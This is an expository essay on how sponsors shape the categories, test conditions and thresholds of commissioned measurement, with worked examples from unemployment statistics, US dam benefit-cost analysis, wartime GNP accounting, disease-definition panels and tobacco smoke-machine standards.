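# How sponsors shape the categories of commissioned measurement, from official statistics to AI evaluations

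## What commissioned measurement is and where a sponsor can influence it

Commissioned measurement is measurement that one party, the sponsor, orders or pays for and another carries out. Sponsors include a labour ministry that funds an employment survey, a drug company that pays for a clinical trial, and an AI developer that hires an outside firm to test its newest model. Most official statistics fit this definition, as does much applied science. The agreement between the two parties, the commission, sets the question, the scope, the resources and the terms for releasing the results.

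A sponsor can get a favourable figure from honest data by influencing what is counted, how a case is recognised and what value of the resulting number will matter. Sociologists and historians of statistics have paid more attention to these earlier decisions, while arguments about sponsors are usually about whether a sponsor pressed experts to change or hide a result.

### Agreeing first, measuring second

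Much of this work goes back to Alain Desrosières (1940–2013), a statistician at INSEE, the French national statistics institute, who also wrote about the history of statistics. In *La statistique, outil de gouvernement et outil de preuve*, Desrosières (2008) summarized his account as *quantifier, c'est convenir puis mesurer* ("to quantify is to agree and then to measure"). The English version in *The Sociology of Quantification*, a survey of the field by Diaz-Bone and Didier (2016), is a little stronger because it replaces "agree" with "invent a convention".

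Desrosières distinguishes measuring from quantifying. Measuring, as natural scientists use the word, assumes that a thing already exists in measurable form, like the height of the Eiffel Tower. Quantifying is broader. It gives numerical form to something people had previously expressed in words, such as intelligence before the IQ test or public opinion before the Gallup poll. This requires conventions, agreed rules that make cases countable and comparable and that the facts alone do not determine. People arrive at these conventions through negotiation, compromise and a lot of coding work, and then measure by applying them. Desrosières illustrates this order with the urn from probability textbooks. Before a statistician can draw coloured balls and infer the proportions inside, people must agree which balls go in and what to call the colours.

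Such an agreement centres on what Desrosières (2011), in *The Economics of Convention and Statistics*, calls a "convention of equivalence", a decision about which things to treat as equal. The American sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this step commensuration, the comparison of different things on a common metric, and study it as social work that takes effort and meets resistance. Diaz-Bone and Didier report that Espeland and Stevens distinguish it from "marking", where a number only labels a category, as a bus number labels a route. Desrosières thought their 1998 article, *Commensuration as a Social Process*, too narrow because it dwelt on pricing, and money is one common scale among many. He also noted that the objection "you can't quantify that" can mean either that quantifying something is impossible or that it shouldn't be allowed. The second meaning applies where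 it was unthinkable to compare slaves with free people.

Desrosières (2014) insists in *Statistics and Social Critique* that inflation and unemployment exist, even though people can define and quantify them in several ways. He argues that the differences between those ways always have a historical and political meaning. "Always" is probably too strong, since some choices about rounding or sample size have no discernible meaning of this kind, but the claim is hard to dispute for the definitions themselves.

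### One hundred people and two unemployment rates

In a hypothetical survey of 100 adults, 90 have jobs, 6 have no job and are looking for one, and 4 have no job and have stopped looking. One statistician counts only the 6 who are looking as unemployed and leaves the other 4 out of the labour force, so she divides 6 by 96 and reports an unemployment rate of 6.25%. Her colleague counts everyone without a job as unemployed, divides 10 by 100 and reports 10%. They used the same interviews and neither made a false entry. Their rates differ because counting the 4 people who stopped looking adds them to both the numerator and the denominator.

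Official statisticians mostly follow a version of the narrower rule. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, counts people as unemployed only if they are without work, are taking active steps to find it and are immediately available for it. Desrosières lists disputes in France over whether one hour a week counts as work, whether registering at the unemployment office is an active step, and whether someone who is ill or on an internship is available. How these disputes are settled would affect the rate in the invented example. If one of the six job seekers is ill and a strict reading excludes her, the rate becomes 5 in 95, or 5.3%. If three of the ninety workers have only an hour or two of work a week and are reclassified as unemployed, it becomes 9 in 96, or 9.4%. The French employment office also sorts registered people into at least eight categories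 of total or partial unemployment in its files, and somebody has to decide which categories go into the monthly figure.

During a fierce dispute over French unemployment figures in spring 2007, a group of researchers and activists called *Autres chiffres du chômage* ("other unemployment numbers") said it was futile to look for a real unemployment number. The group proposed counting a wider category, workers who were unemployed or in inadequate employment. Desrosières admired the idea but thought it too bold for the time, because the group had too few scientific, political and administrative allies to get it adopted. He distinguished the proposal from the routine accusations of "vulgar manipulations" made about such figures.

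### Influence on the answer and influence on the question

A sponsor influences the answer when it leaves the question unchanged but has data falsified, dropped or suppressed. Suppose a ministry has two of the six job seekers recorded as employed. The unemployment rate falls to 4 in 96, or 4.2%. An auditor who reinterviews the same hundred people will find the two false entries.

A sponsor influences the question when it shapes the categories, the test conditions or the thresholds. Suppose instead that the ministry persuades its statisticians to leave out the four people who have stopped looking. The auditor interviews everyone again, confirms every entry and approves the 6.25% figure. This kind of audit checks whether the entries follow the rule, not whether the rule was good or who wanted it.

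France had an open case of the second sort around 1990. A planned anti-smoking law would raise cigarette prices, which led to a suggestion to remove tobacco from the consumer price index so that the increase would not show up as inflation. Wage claims rely on that index, so there were protests. Officials decided to publish two indexes, one with tobacco and one without, and left managers and unions to work out which to use. Nobody had proposed falsifying any prices. The change was visible because people already had a familiar index to defend. When a convention is part of a measure's first edition, there is no earlier version whose alteration could prompt a protest.

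The data that a critic would need may also be missing. If the interviewers in the example discard the record of anyone who is not looking for work, nobody can later calculate the 10% rate from the file. The data that do exist tend to fit the scheme that produced them. Desrosières describes work by Bénédicte Reynaud on French collective agreements, which classify jobs and pay differently in each industry. Pay surveys that borrowed their variables from those agreements "rediscovered" the management models already built into them. Pierre Rivard observed more generally that the data will support an explanation based on such codes, because the codes shaped the data. Robert Salais, an economist who had worked at INSEE, found a link between the existence of offices for the unemployed and people describing themselves as unemployed in surveys. A government might therefore raise the count by opening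 offices, without changing the questionnaire, but the link could also run the other way, since officials have reason to open offices where many people are out of work.

Publishing the rules beside the number would help, and good statistical practice demands it. But Desrosières remarks that a statistical argument works best "stark-naked", and that too much documentation kills the data. A sponsor who wants a persuasive figure therefore has a reason to leave the conventions in an appendix. The conventions also can't always be traced to a particular decision. In *Approcher les données de gestion au moyen de la sociologie historique*, Pillon studied how France's employment agencies came to compare their results with one another in real time. He found it very difficult to identify a moment of sudden change, and describes a gradual amendment of the counting arrangements, with periods of hard struggle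 and calmer ones.

### From construct to report

Several decisions go into turning what people want to know about into the figure they read, and different parties can influence each one. The table continues the invented example and adds a rule, also invented, that extra benefits start when unemployment passes 8%.

| Step | What somebody decides | In the example | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
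| Construct | What the measurement should capture | Lack of work | Sponsor, legislators, public critics |
| Category | Which cases belong together | Whether the four who stopped looking are unemployed | Sponsor, legislators, international bodies, expert committees |
| Operationalisation | How to observe and score a case | The interview question on job search and the period it covers | Statisticians and contractors; the sponsor through the budget |
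| Metric | How to calculate the figure | 6 in 96, or 10 in 100 | Statisticians; the sponsor through the terms of the commission |
| Threshold | At what value something happens | Extra benefits above 8% | Sponsor, legislators, regulators |
| Report | Which figures appear, and with what caveats | One rate or both | The measurer; the sponsor, if the contract gives it a say |

With the threshold at 8%, the choice between the two categories determines whether anyone receives the extra benefits. A sponsor who wants a particular outcome at the fifth step can therefore secure it at the second, where the dispute appears to be about definitions.

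Diaz-Bone and Didier use the term "statistical chains", which they credit to Desrosières and his INSEE colleague Laurent Thévenot, for the whole sequence from the invention of a category to its use. They stress that setting up categories is costly, so whoever pays has some influence over the result even without discussing a definition. For example, funding partly determines how often a survey takes place, and frequency mattered for the two French sources on unemployment. The sample survey applied the three international conditions but took place yearly, and later quarterly. The employment office's files were of poorer quality but came out every month, which gave them what Desrosières calls a decisive advantage with politicians and the press.

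Legislators can shape what is measured before statisticians begin their work. IEA Nantes (2010), a French institute for advanced study, summarizes research on the history of statistics as finding that law "pre-formats" the objects that statisticians go on to quantify. A government can also openly ask for a new question. Desrosières (2012), in *Est-il bon, est-il méchant?*, recalls that the French government asked the economists Amartya Sen, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi for reforms to the calculation of gross domestic product, because the existing figure seemed inadequate as a measure of the wealth a nation creates in a year. In this case a sponsor influenced the question, but few people would call that an abuse.

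Later steps can also shape earlier ones. In the National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences*, George Bohrnstedt of the American Institutes for Research observes that indicators often determine a construct as well as reflect it. Once the evening news reports the 6.25% figure, "unemployment" comes to mean the situation of those six people, and that meaning can outlast the body that paid for the survey.

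### The sociology of knowledge and science and technology studies

The sociology of knowledge studies how people's position in society affects what they take to be true. Karl Mannheim's *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), a classic of the field, distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. A reader may doubt an opponent's particular statements and look for the lie or self-deception behind them, or may ask how the opponent's whole outlook, including its concepts, grew out of a social situation. The distinction is close to the one between falsifying data and choosing categories. Mannheim largely exempted mathematics and the natural sciences from the second kind of suspicion. David Bloor rejected that exemption in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under his symmetry principle, the same types of cause should explain both true and false beliefs. In the example of the hundred people, an analyst following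 this principle cannot explain the 6.25% rate by the ministry's interests and the 10% rate by common sense, since unions and activists have interests too. The principle does not determine which rate is better for a given purpose, and critics dispute whether an analyst can ever show that an interest caused a scientific choice.

Science and technology studies, which took shape as a field in the 1970s, moved the inquiry from outlooks to laboratories, instruments and paperwork. For *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar observed biologists at the Salk Institute in California and traced how bench readings became accepted facts. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star similarly examined classification schemes in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). Desrosières took the idea of a convention of equivalence partly from Latour, so the two literatures overlap. But in *Quantitative Marbling*,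 Didier resists treating the history and sociology of quantification as a simple sub-domain of science and technology studies, arguing that its tools suit a wide range of social situations. A study of sponsors can usefully borrow from both literatures the habit of checking the contract, the questionnaire and the code book to find out who wrote which line.

### A weak claim, a strong claim and their rival

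Two claims about sponsors are easily confused. The weak claim is that sponsors influence categories, so at least some of the categories, test conditions or thresholds would have been different under another sponsor, or under the same sponsor with other purposes. The strong claim is that sponsors determine categories, so the sponsor's goals are enough to explain them and the experts only fill in the details. A third view opposes both claims and holds that categories follow from the subject matter, or from the training and habits of the experts who do the work. On that view, a pathologist sorts tumours by tissue because different tissues behave differently, whoever is paying.

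The history of the French price index gives this rival view some support. Until the early 1950s, unions and employers negotiated the basket of goods, including whether it should contain tobacco and alcohol, and the unions based their case on what a worker's family needed. Then statisticians began surveying household budgets and could fill the basket with what people actually bought, so evidence replaced much of the negotiation. Someone still had to decide whose purchases to follow, and for a long time the published index covered only manual workers and employees.

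The evidence from classifications is more mixed. The statistician Jean Porte drew up France's official scheme of occupations at the start of the 1950s. According to Desrosières, later researchers at INSEE found that it combined general logical criteria with resemblance to typical cases in an apparently disordered way, which annoyed both Marxist and neoclassical theorists. It is difficult to see any single sponsor's interest in this mixture, which looks more like the product of coders' craft. The classification of industries points more towards sponsors' influence. Bernard Guibert, Jean Laganier and Michel Volle showed in 1971 that French officials since the eighteenth century had sorted industries first by raw material, later by production technique and finally by the use of the product. Industries could evidently be sorted in all three ways, though French industry changed a great deal over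 the period.

On a larger scale, the strong claim becomes the familiar thesis that dominant classes steer statistics to suit themselves. Desrosières answers it by citing the American historian Theodore Porter, who called statistics a tool of weakness. Established groups can often rely on arrangements that seem natural and need no figures to defend them, while their challengers, often from the educated middle class, count things to make an injustice visible. Diaz-Bone and Didier also reject the assumption that categories serve only certain classes or special interests, because people have to interpret and apply them in particular situations, and the effects reach even those who set up the tool. They offer this as a position for discussion rather than a finding. Porter's argument is supported by historical cases. German unions organised large surveys of wages and employment in the late nineteenth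 century, and the CGT, the strongest French union, published its own price index until the 1980s. The CGT's index is hard to reconcile with the view that statistics belong to the powerful, but it fits the weak claim well, since a different sponsor produced a different index.

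## How a commission decides what is counted

A union and a government can agree on every price and still publish different price indexes, because they want the figure for different purposes. A sponsor's purpose shapes the figure through the brief. The sponsor has a decision to make, such as whether to build a dam or how many tanks to order, and the brief lists the quantities that bear on that decision. Experts then work out how to estimate those quantities, often with great care, but they have little reason to ask whether the list is complete, since nobody is paying them to do that.

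A hypothetical dam shows how much can depend on which benefits an agency counts. The dam would cost $100 million, prevent $70 million of flood damage, water crops worth $40 million and provide recreation worth $15 million. An agency whose brief covers only floods gets a benefit-cost ratio of 0.7 and rejects the dam. Counting irrigation as well raises the ratio to 1.1, and the dam goes ahead. Adding recreation would raise it to 1.25. Even if hydrologists spent years refining the flood estimate and raised it to $75 million, the first agency would still reject the dam.

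### The Army engineers and the benefit test

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and shipping channels for the federal government, was an early user of such calculations. Before 1936 it surveyed river basins for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control, in studies known as the 308 reports after the House document that ordered them. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps estimated some benefits and costs in these reports to discipline its own growing programmes. The geographer Gilbert White, who saw the reports constantly at the time, calls these efforts "rudimentary" in the Corps' oral history *Gilbert F. White*.

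The Flood Control Act of 1936 turned the comparison of benefits with costs into a legal condition. The federal government should take part in flood-control works if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue are in excess of the estimated costs", as quoted by the National Academies, and if people's lives and social security were otherwise adversely affected. Congress set a threshold, a ratio of one, without defining a benefit. The act's wording includes benefits to anyone, but it has no equivalent phrase for people who bear costs, such as a farmer whose land the reservoir will cover. Theodore Porter described the act as a heroic attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits", which makes it an unusual commission, since the sponsor was partly trying to restrain itself.

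The benefits the engineers could count depended largely on which agency they worked for. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's (1997) review of Porter's work, recounts the struggles of the New Deal years between the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department's dam-building agency. The Corps had a mandate for flood control and the Bureau for irrigation, and each produced cost-benefit analyses that suited its mandate. Large and small farmers took sides and manipulated the analyses. The choice of agency mattered to them because reclamation law restricted subsidised water to farms of up to 160 acres, and large landowners hoped to escape that limit if the Corps built the dam.

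The list of counted benefits could also grow without any advance in measurement. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers history, White's interviewer remarks that the engineers hadn't seemed too reluctant to count recreation in the benefit-cost ratio once the rules allowed it. People had presumably been fishing in the reservoirs before the rules changed.

Porter tells the wider story in the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* of *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Army Corps of Engineers's numbers on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. That changed around 1940. Electric utilities and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, attacked the economic case for these projects. Porter gives more weight to the intense conflict between the Corps and other government agencies,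 above all the Bureau of Reclamation and the Department of Agriculture. These agencies were harder to dismiss because they had their own engineers and calculations.

The agencies first tried to negotiate. In 1946 a committee of the Corps, the departments of the Interior, Agriculture and Commerce, and the Federal Power Commission appointed a subcommittee to formulate "mutually acceptable principles and procedures" for benefits and costs. The members were looking for rules that no agency would refuse, and several of them had projects that would be evaluated under those rules. The subcommittee produced the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), generally called the Green Book. In 1952 the president's Bureau of the Budget issued its own instructions, Circular A-47.

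Porter regards the negotiations as a failure. The agencies could not agree on uniform methods, so they had to justify their makeshift techniques with economic theory, and local office practices became a body of rational principles. Even a uniform method would not have settled every choice. A national water-policy report criticized officials in its chapter *Evaluation* for generally assessing one project at a time, with an emphasis on economics and engineering, which set localities competing with one another. A town could learn whether its own dam passed, but not whether a different group of projects would have served the whole river better.

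This history fits Porter's view of statistics as a tool of weakness, because strict rules came more from outside pressure than from the agencies' own strength. Writing 25 years after the book, Porter said the engineers adopted cost-benefit accounting reluctantly, since they had definite ideas about where canals and dams belonged and were used to settling plans through political negotiation. As public works expanded under the New Deal, critics and competitors challenged this, and the engineers responded "with the pose that it was all a matter of calculation". They then had to keep up the pose, because opponents could hold them to the standard at public hearings and in court. Porter calls his story one of "ineluctable distrust" rather than trust.

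In an interview for Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter adds that the authority to deviate from the rules is a form of power, and that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to do so. A comparison Ravetz draws from the book supports him. Despite serious scandals, Victorian accountants and actuaries had enough standing to deflect the British government's attempts to impose standard accounting on insurance firms, by appealing to their own skill and judgment and to the need to spare the public unnecessary alarm. The American engineers lacked the standing to resist in this way.

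Porter's argument explains why the rules became strict much better than it explains their content. Distrust pushed the Corps towards a calculation that outsiders could check, but each agency's mandate from Congress more simply explains why one began from flood damage and the other from crops. Strict rules also did not end the quarrels. A Cato Institute article on flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin, where people have fought over it for more than a century, finds that benefit-cost analysis failed to relieve the gridlock and even contributed to it.

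### Kuznets, Gilbert and the cost of a war

Estimates of national income in the United States also began with a legislature's request. In 1932, three years into the Great Depression, the Senate instructed the Commerce Department to estimate the country's income for 1929 to 1932. Simon Kuznets, an economist on loan from the private National Bureau of Economic Research, took charge in January 1933 and delivered the results a year later, according to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part 2*. Income had fallen by more than half in current dollars, or by about 30% after adjusting for falling prices.

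The request influenced the estimates. PRIME's *Origins of National Income* argues that Kuznets concentrated on "the business life of the nation" because Congress had commissioned a study of an economic collapse, and the collapse had happened in business. This explanation is plausible for some of the boundaries but not all. Kane's *Measures and Motivations* (2013), a history he researched while working at the Commerce Department's statistical bureau, reports that Kuznets thought unpaid household work belonged in national income in principle. He left it out because economists lacked adequate data and an agreed method, which explains the omission better than the Senate's request does.

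Kuznets wanted national income to approximate the net benefit people received from production, though he knew the measure would be imperfect. He therefore tried to separate final products, which people want for themselves, from intermediate ones used up in making something else. Flour that a baker buys is intermediate and the loaf is final. He applied the same distinction to government. When officials regulate or assist companies, they supply an input to business, and he treated business taxes as its price. He also counted commuting costs and national defence among "regrettable necessities", expenses people incur only because of how they have to live and work. In a 1937 passage reprinted in Econlib's *Highlight from Diane Coyle’s GDP* (2014), he looked forward to estimates that would subtract all spending on armaments.

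Four years later, the government's war planners instead wanted to know whether the country could make enough weapons fast enough, and how far civilian living standards would have to fall if it did, according to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*. Coyle, an economist and historian of GDP, concludes that Kuznets was out of tune with his times. She argues that the prewar definitions would have shown the economy shrinking if output for private consumption fell, even while war spending raised output elsewhere.

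That is true of the measure Kuznets hoped for, but less clearly true of the series Commerce was publishing, which added up incomes and so included the wages of people in tank factories. In Kane's account, the forecasts for mobilisation had national income rising from $94 billion in 1941 to $110 billion in 1943. The problem arose when analysts subtracted the defence budget, $13 billion for 1941 and a planned $56 billion for 1943, and concluded that everything other than war would have to shrink by a third, from $81 billion to $54 billion.

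Milton Gilbert, who directed the Commerce estimates from 1941, objected in March 1942 to subtracting the defence budget from national income, because the two used different kinds of price. The defence budget recorded what the government paid, including taxes embedded in the price, but national income excluded business taxes and the wear on machinery. He proposed subtracting defence from gross national product (GNP) instead, which included both. To calculate GNP for 1941, Commerce started with a national income of $94.7 billion, added $17.6 billion in business taxes and $10.4 billion in depreciation and similar charges, and deducted $3.2 billion for the revaluation of inventories. The total was $119.5 billion.

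The larger total made bigger production targets look attainable, partly because taxes could help pay for the war and firms could put off replacing machinery. The breakdown of spending also mattered. Gilbert's office estimated that about 42% of the war output required for 1943 could come from more workers, longer hours and higher productivity. Another 48% would come from investment and durable goods such as cars, and only about 10% at the expense of services, non-durable goods such as food and clothing, and civilian government. For a president deciding how many tanks to order, this was a far more useful answer than a cut of one third.

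The invented economy below isolates the dispute over war goods and leaves taxes and depreciation aside.

| Invented economy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 70 | 65 | −7.1% |
| Investment | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Civilian government | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| War goods | 15 | 30 | +100% |
| Output with war goods counted | 100 | 105 | +5% |
| Output without war goods | 85 | 75 | −11.8% |

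An official who needs to know how much the factories can produce would count war goods and see output rise by 5%, while one worried about households would exclude them and see it fall by 11.8%. The directions reverse if peace in year 3 cuts war goods to 10 while consumption and investment together recover from 75 to 90. Output with war goods then falls from 105 to 100, or by 4.8%, and output without them rises by 20%. Historians face the same problem. The economic historian Robert Higgs, writing for the Independent Institute, notes that the belief that war ended the Depression usually rests partly on the large rise in real GNP. He objects that a wartime command economy can't readily be compared with the years before or after.

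Kuznets and the Commerce Department argued for years. In *National Product, War and Prewar*, Gilbert, Staehle and colleagues (1944) exchanged comments with Kuznets over his wartime study, and the two sides returned to the subject in 1948, after the department had built its estimates into a full system of accounts.

Kuznets had a strong case. He admitted that his own test was subjective, but argued that every measure of final product depends on somebody's view of what production is for, unless it only records the volume of transactions. The Commerce Department counted everything the government bought as final, so public spending would raise measured growth by definition, whether or not anybody was better off, and comparisons between war and peace would mean very little. He wrote that production "was for man, not man for production", and suggested classifying spending by its use and perhaps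 publishing several versions of the total.

Gilbert and his colleagues replied that such a test could not be carried out. They classified purchases mainly by buyer, counting as final whatever households and government bought, along with business purchases of buildings and equipment. Clerks could apply that rule, whereas the test would require them to decide how much of a road serves hauliers and how much serves families, or which train fares are regrettable, and to keep those judgments consistent over decades of social change. George Jaszi, one of Gilbert's co-authors, thought it impossible even to separate government services to business from those to individuals. He later counted helping to bring Kuznets's definition "down to earth" among his main contributions.

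The practical objection is serious, and it bears on sponsors too, because a definition that requires hundreds of judgments about what is beneficial gives a government a chance to influence each one. But it is an objection to replacing GNP with a welfare measure, and it doesn't apply to Kuznets's suggestion of several totals. Armaments are easy enough to identify, so Commerce could have printed the last two lines of the table side by side.

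A government's needs clearly influenced which measure its economists chose, but did not determine it. The same department published both measures, and the change between them followed a change in what the government needed to decide. But Commerce did not invent GNP for the war. The economist Clark Warburton had used the term in 1934 and had included business taxes in the measure, so the war helped to select a category that already existed. Wartime Britain also needed a measure of capacity, but its economists made a different choice. John Maynard Keynes preferred to value output by payments to labour and capital, without taxes such as those on sales, because he thought this gave a better picture of the resources that could be diverted to fighting. British accountants also gave more prominence to totals net of depreciation.

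### Widening the definition of a disease

Medical definitions work in a similar way, because moving a threshold changes how many people count as patients. *The creation of the health consumer* reports that expert committees lowered several thresholds in the 1990s. The new definitions alone raised the number of potential cases in the United States by 14% for diabetes, 35% for high blood pressure, 42% for overweight and 86% for high cholesterol.

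Panels of specialists usually set disease definitions, under a professional society or a public body such as the National Institutes of Health. Drug companies do not commission these definitions, but they may pay the people who write them, as consultants, speakers or researchers. In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) examined how often panels widened definitions and how often panel members had received such payments. They listed common conditions, drawing on the costliest adult diseases and the best-selling drugs in the United States, then looked for the latest panel publication on each between 2000 and April 2013. Their final sample was 16 publications on 14 conditions.

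Ten of the publications proposed widening the disease definition, one proposed narrowing it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels lowered a threshold or adopted a test that would pick up cases earlier. Others created a category that precedes the disease, such as "pre-hypertension" for blood pressure that doctors had previously considered normal. Of the 14 panels that published disclosures, 12 had chairs with industry ties, and an average of 75% of members had such ties. Members with ties were connected to a median of seven companies. On the panel that introduced pre-hypertension, 9 of 11 members disclosed ties, and three makers of blood-pressure drugs each had ties to 8 members.

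These figures can't show that the payments caused the widening, as Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge. Testing that would require a comparison group of panels without industry ties, ideally ruling on the same conditions, but only one panel in the sample declared that its members had no relevant conflicts. Its proposal, on type 2 diabetes, was among the five with an unclear effect. On the one panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties. New tests and new evidence of risk could have led specialists without industry ties to the same definitions.

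The sample also limits the findings. The list was built partly from best-selling drugs, which favours fields where companies have most reason to hire specialists, so the 75% figure may not hold across medicine. The search also favoured publications that proposed changes, so the study cannot show how often panels leave a definition unchanged. A wider definition is not necessarily worse, either. The follow-up article *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* accepts that earlier diagnosis can improve health in many cases, for example when people with high blood pressure change their habits or start medication.

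The panels' neglect of harms may be the more telling result. Most could give reasons for the change, such as evidence of future risk or the need for a common standard in research. Only six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms, all briefly, and none assessed them rigorously. Harms matter as much as benefits here, because treating more people exposes more of them to side effects, and a diagnosis can cause worry or affect insurance. A narrow brief could also explain the omission, since a panel convened to decide who has a disease may not see the consequences of the diagnosis as part of its job, regardless of who pays its members.

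### Questions that nobody commissions

In a 2010 article, the sociologist Scott Frickel, the anthropologist David Hess and colleagues called gaps of this kind "undone science". They defined it as research that social movements or other civil society groups consider potentially valuable to the public, but that institutions leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored. The argument about commissions concerns which items go on a list, and this idea extends it to lists that are never drawn up.

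People living beside petrochemical plants in Louisiana suspected that bursts of pollution were making them ill, so when the smell was bad they collected air in cheap home-made samplers called buckets. Each sample covered a few minutes, but the regulators' standards applied to average concentrations over much longer periods. Officials therefore had no accepted way to judge a brief peak and gave the samples little weight. The residents had data but lacked research on short exposures to many chemicals at once, and a standard based on that research. Neither the companies nor the state had much incentive to pay for this work.

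Such a gap is difficult to prove, because most of the endless questions nobody has investigated aren't worth the money. Frickel, Hess and colleagues therefore require that somebody has identified a need for the research. This gives a historian something to look for, but it misses questions that never occurred to anyone because nothing in the existing figures suggested them. It also makes the finding depend on who is organised enough to complain. A company might sincerely describe a study of its own product's benefits as undone.

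Even where people agree that research is missing, a sponsor's lack of interest is only one possible reason. The work may have been too expensive, technically infeasible, unethical, or dull to the people who could have done it. Minutes of a meeting that removed a question, or a rejected grant application, would help to identify the reason, but often there is no refusal to find. White recalled that the Corps's engineers readily agreed in principle with a kind of project analysis he favoured but then held back from doing it, so an archive of their correspondence might contain only encouragement.

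The US government stopped measuring national income for a while, and part of the record survives. The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, published estimates in 1926, but Congress refused to fund the research the following year. The best private series ended in 1929, so when senators took up the subject in 1931, with the economy in collapse, they had no figures for the collapse. The record shows that the work could be done and that Congress declined to pay for more of it, but not whether Congress preferred not to know or was saving money.

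## How sponsors influence test conditions, comparisons and scoring

Two laboratories measuring the same thing can publish different figures if they run the test differently. For decades regulators and tobacco companies agreed to express a cigarette's tar in milligrams, but someone had to decide how hard the testing machine would puff. Psychiatrists largely share scales for rating schizophrenia, but whoever designs a drug trial decides which rival drug the comparison group takes, at what dose, and which of several results will count as the outcome. These choices are written into technical standards and trial protocols that few outsiders read, and the organisation paying for the test often writes the first draft.

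### Why a test has to resemble use

People run tests to predict what will happen outside the test. A car maker runs an engine on a bench to learn how it will perform on the road, and the prediction works only if the bench resembles the road in the ways that matter. Trevor Pinch made this step, which he called projection, central to a 1993 article on the sociology of testing, and argued that it depends on a judgment of similarity. Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others. People cannot tell from the test data alone which differences matter, so they have to settle that among themselves, and they can reopen the question later.

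Pinch drew on Donald MacKenzie's research on nuclear missiles, which MacKenzie presented in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The US Air Force tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field, and without the extra preparation that a test launch involves. Supporters of manned bombers, which competed with missiles for money, stressed these differences. Defenders of the missiles replied that the conditions were similar enough and that calculations could correct for the difference in gravity. Both sides could make their case without disputing where any test warhead had landed.

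Some objections are still better than others. Engineers can measure gravity along the northern route, and nobody thinks the colour of the paint matters. But each check costs money and requires another judgment about what counts as similar, so these arguments tend to end when the participants stop pressing them, with some differences unexamined. A sponsor can affect when they end by choosing which checks to pay for. People now have similar arguments about the harness, the software around an AI model in a test.

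### What the cigarette machine measures

To measure tar, a technician first keeps the cigarettes at a fixed temperature and humidity so that they burn alike. A machine lights them and draws a puff of 35 millilitres over two seconds, once every 60 seconds, until each cigarette burns down to a set length. *ISO 3308*, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), prescribes these puffs, and *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* lists the settings. A pad traps the particles in the smoke. The laboratory weighs them, subtracts the water and nicotine, and reports the rest as tar.

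Cigarette makers could lower this figure without changing the tobacco by putting tiny holes in the filter. The machine draws air through the holes along with the smoke, so part of each 35-millilitre puff is air. Smokers often cover some of the holes with their lips or fingers. Smokers who get less nicotine than they are used to also tend to take bigger or more frequent puffs, which researchers call compensation.

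Two hypothetical cigarettes contain the same tobacco, and their undiluted smoke carries 0.04 milligrams of tar per millilitre. One has a plain filter, and the other has a filter that lets in air, so half of each puff a smoking machine takes is air. For simplicity, each cigarette lasts ten puffs.

| Who or what is smoking | Plain filter | Ventilated filter |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, 35 mL puffs, holes open | 14 mg | 7 mg |
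| Machine, 55 mL puffs, holes covered | 22 mg | 22 mg |
| A smoker who compensates | 14 mg (35 mL puffs) | 15 mg (50 mL puffs, half the holes covered) |

The ventilated cigarette yields half as much tar as the plain one in the standard test. This smoker gets slightly more tar from the ventilated cigarette, and the two yield the same amount at the second machine setting. A company could truthfully print the 7 milligrams on the pack, and an inspector who repeated the standard test would get the same result.

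The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, adopted a very similar method in 1967. It said then that the purpose was to measure how much tar and nicotine a machine-smoked cigarette generates, not how much any human smoker inhales. The method could rank cigarettes under one set of conditions. But manufacturers used the readings to support names such as "light", "mild" and "ultra-light", which many smokers took to mean that they would inhale less tar and nicotine. The companies had applied the machine results to people, although published studies, some of them funded by the industry, had found that people smoke differently from the machine.

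### Who wrote the smoking standard

CORESTA, a research association that tobacco-industry chemists founded in 1955, did much of the technical work behind the ISO standards. It developed and tested methods, then passed them to ISO's technical committee on tobacco, whose members voted on them. Of the 52 people who attended the committee's 1995 plenary meeting in South Africa, only seven identified themselves as representing a national standards body, and two more came from the committee's secretariat.

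Company documents made public through US litigation describe this arrangement frankly. A research employee at Philip Morris Europe wrote in 1993 that the industry controlled both organisations, and advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. CORESTA minutes from 1996 record that government laboratories were "eager to have their say", with ISO's support. For a planned standard on hand-rolled cigarettes, CORESTA proposed to choose the methods itself and then invite outside laboratories to help validate them. Those laboratories could have checked whether the methods gave repeatable figures, but would have had little say over whether they were the right methods.

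The companies could also disagree over a test, as they did in the 1980s over Barclay, a cigarette from British American Tobacco (BAT). Air entered its filter through four channels along the outside, and BAT sold it as an ultra-light with 1 milligram of tar. Blocking the channels raised the reading to 5 milligrams, and a smoker's lips inevitably blocked some of them. Philip Morris complained that the standard test didn't suit this design and that the extra air was "leakage" rather than ventilation. BAT replied that people got more tar from every ventilated cigarette than the test machine measured, so a larger gap was no reason to treat Barclay differently.

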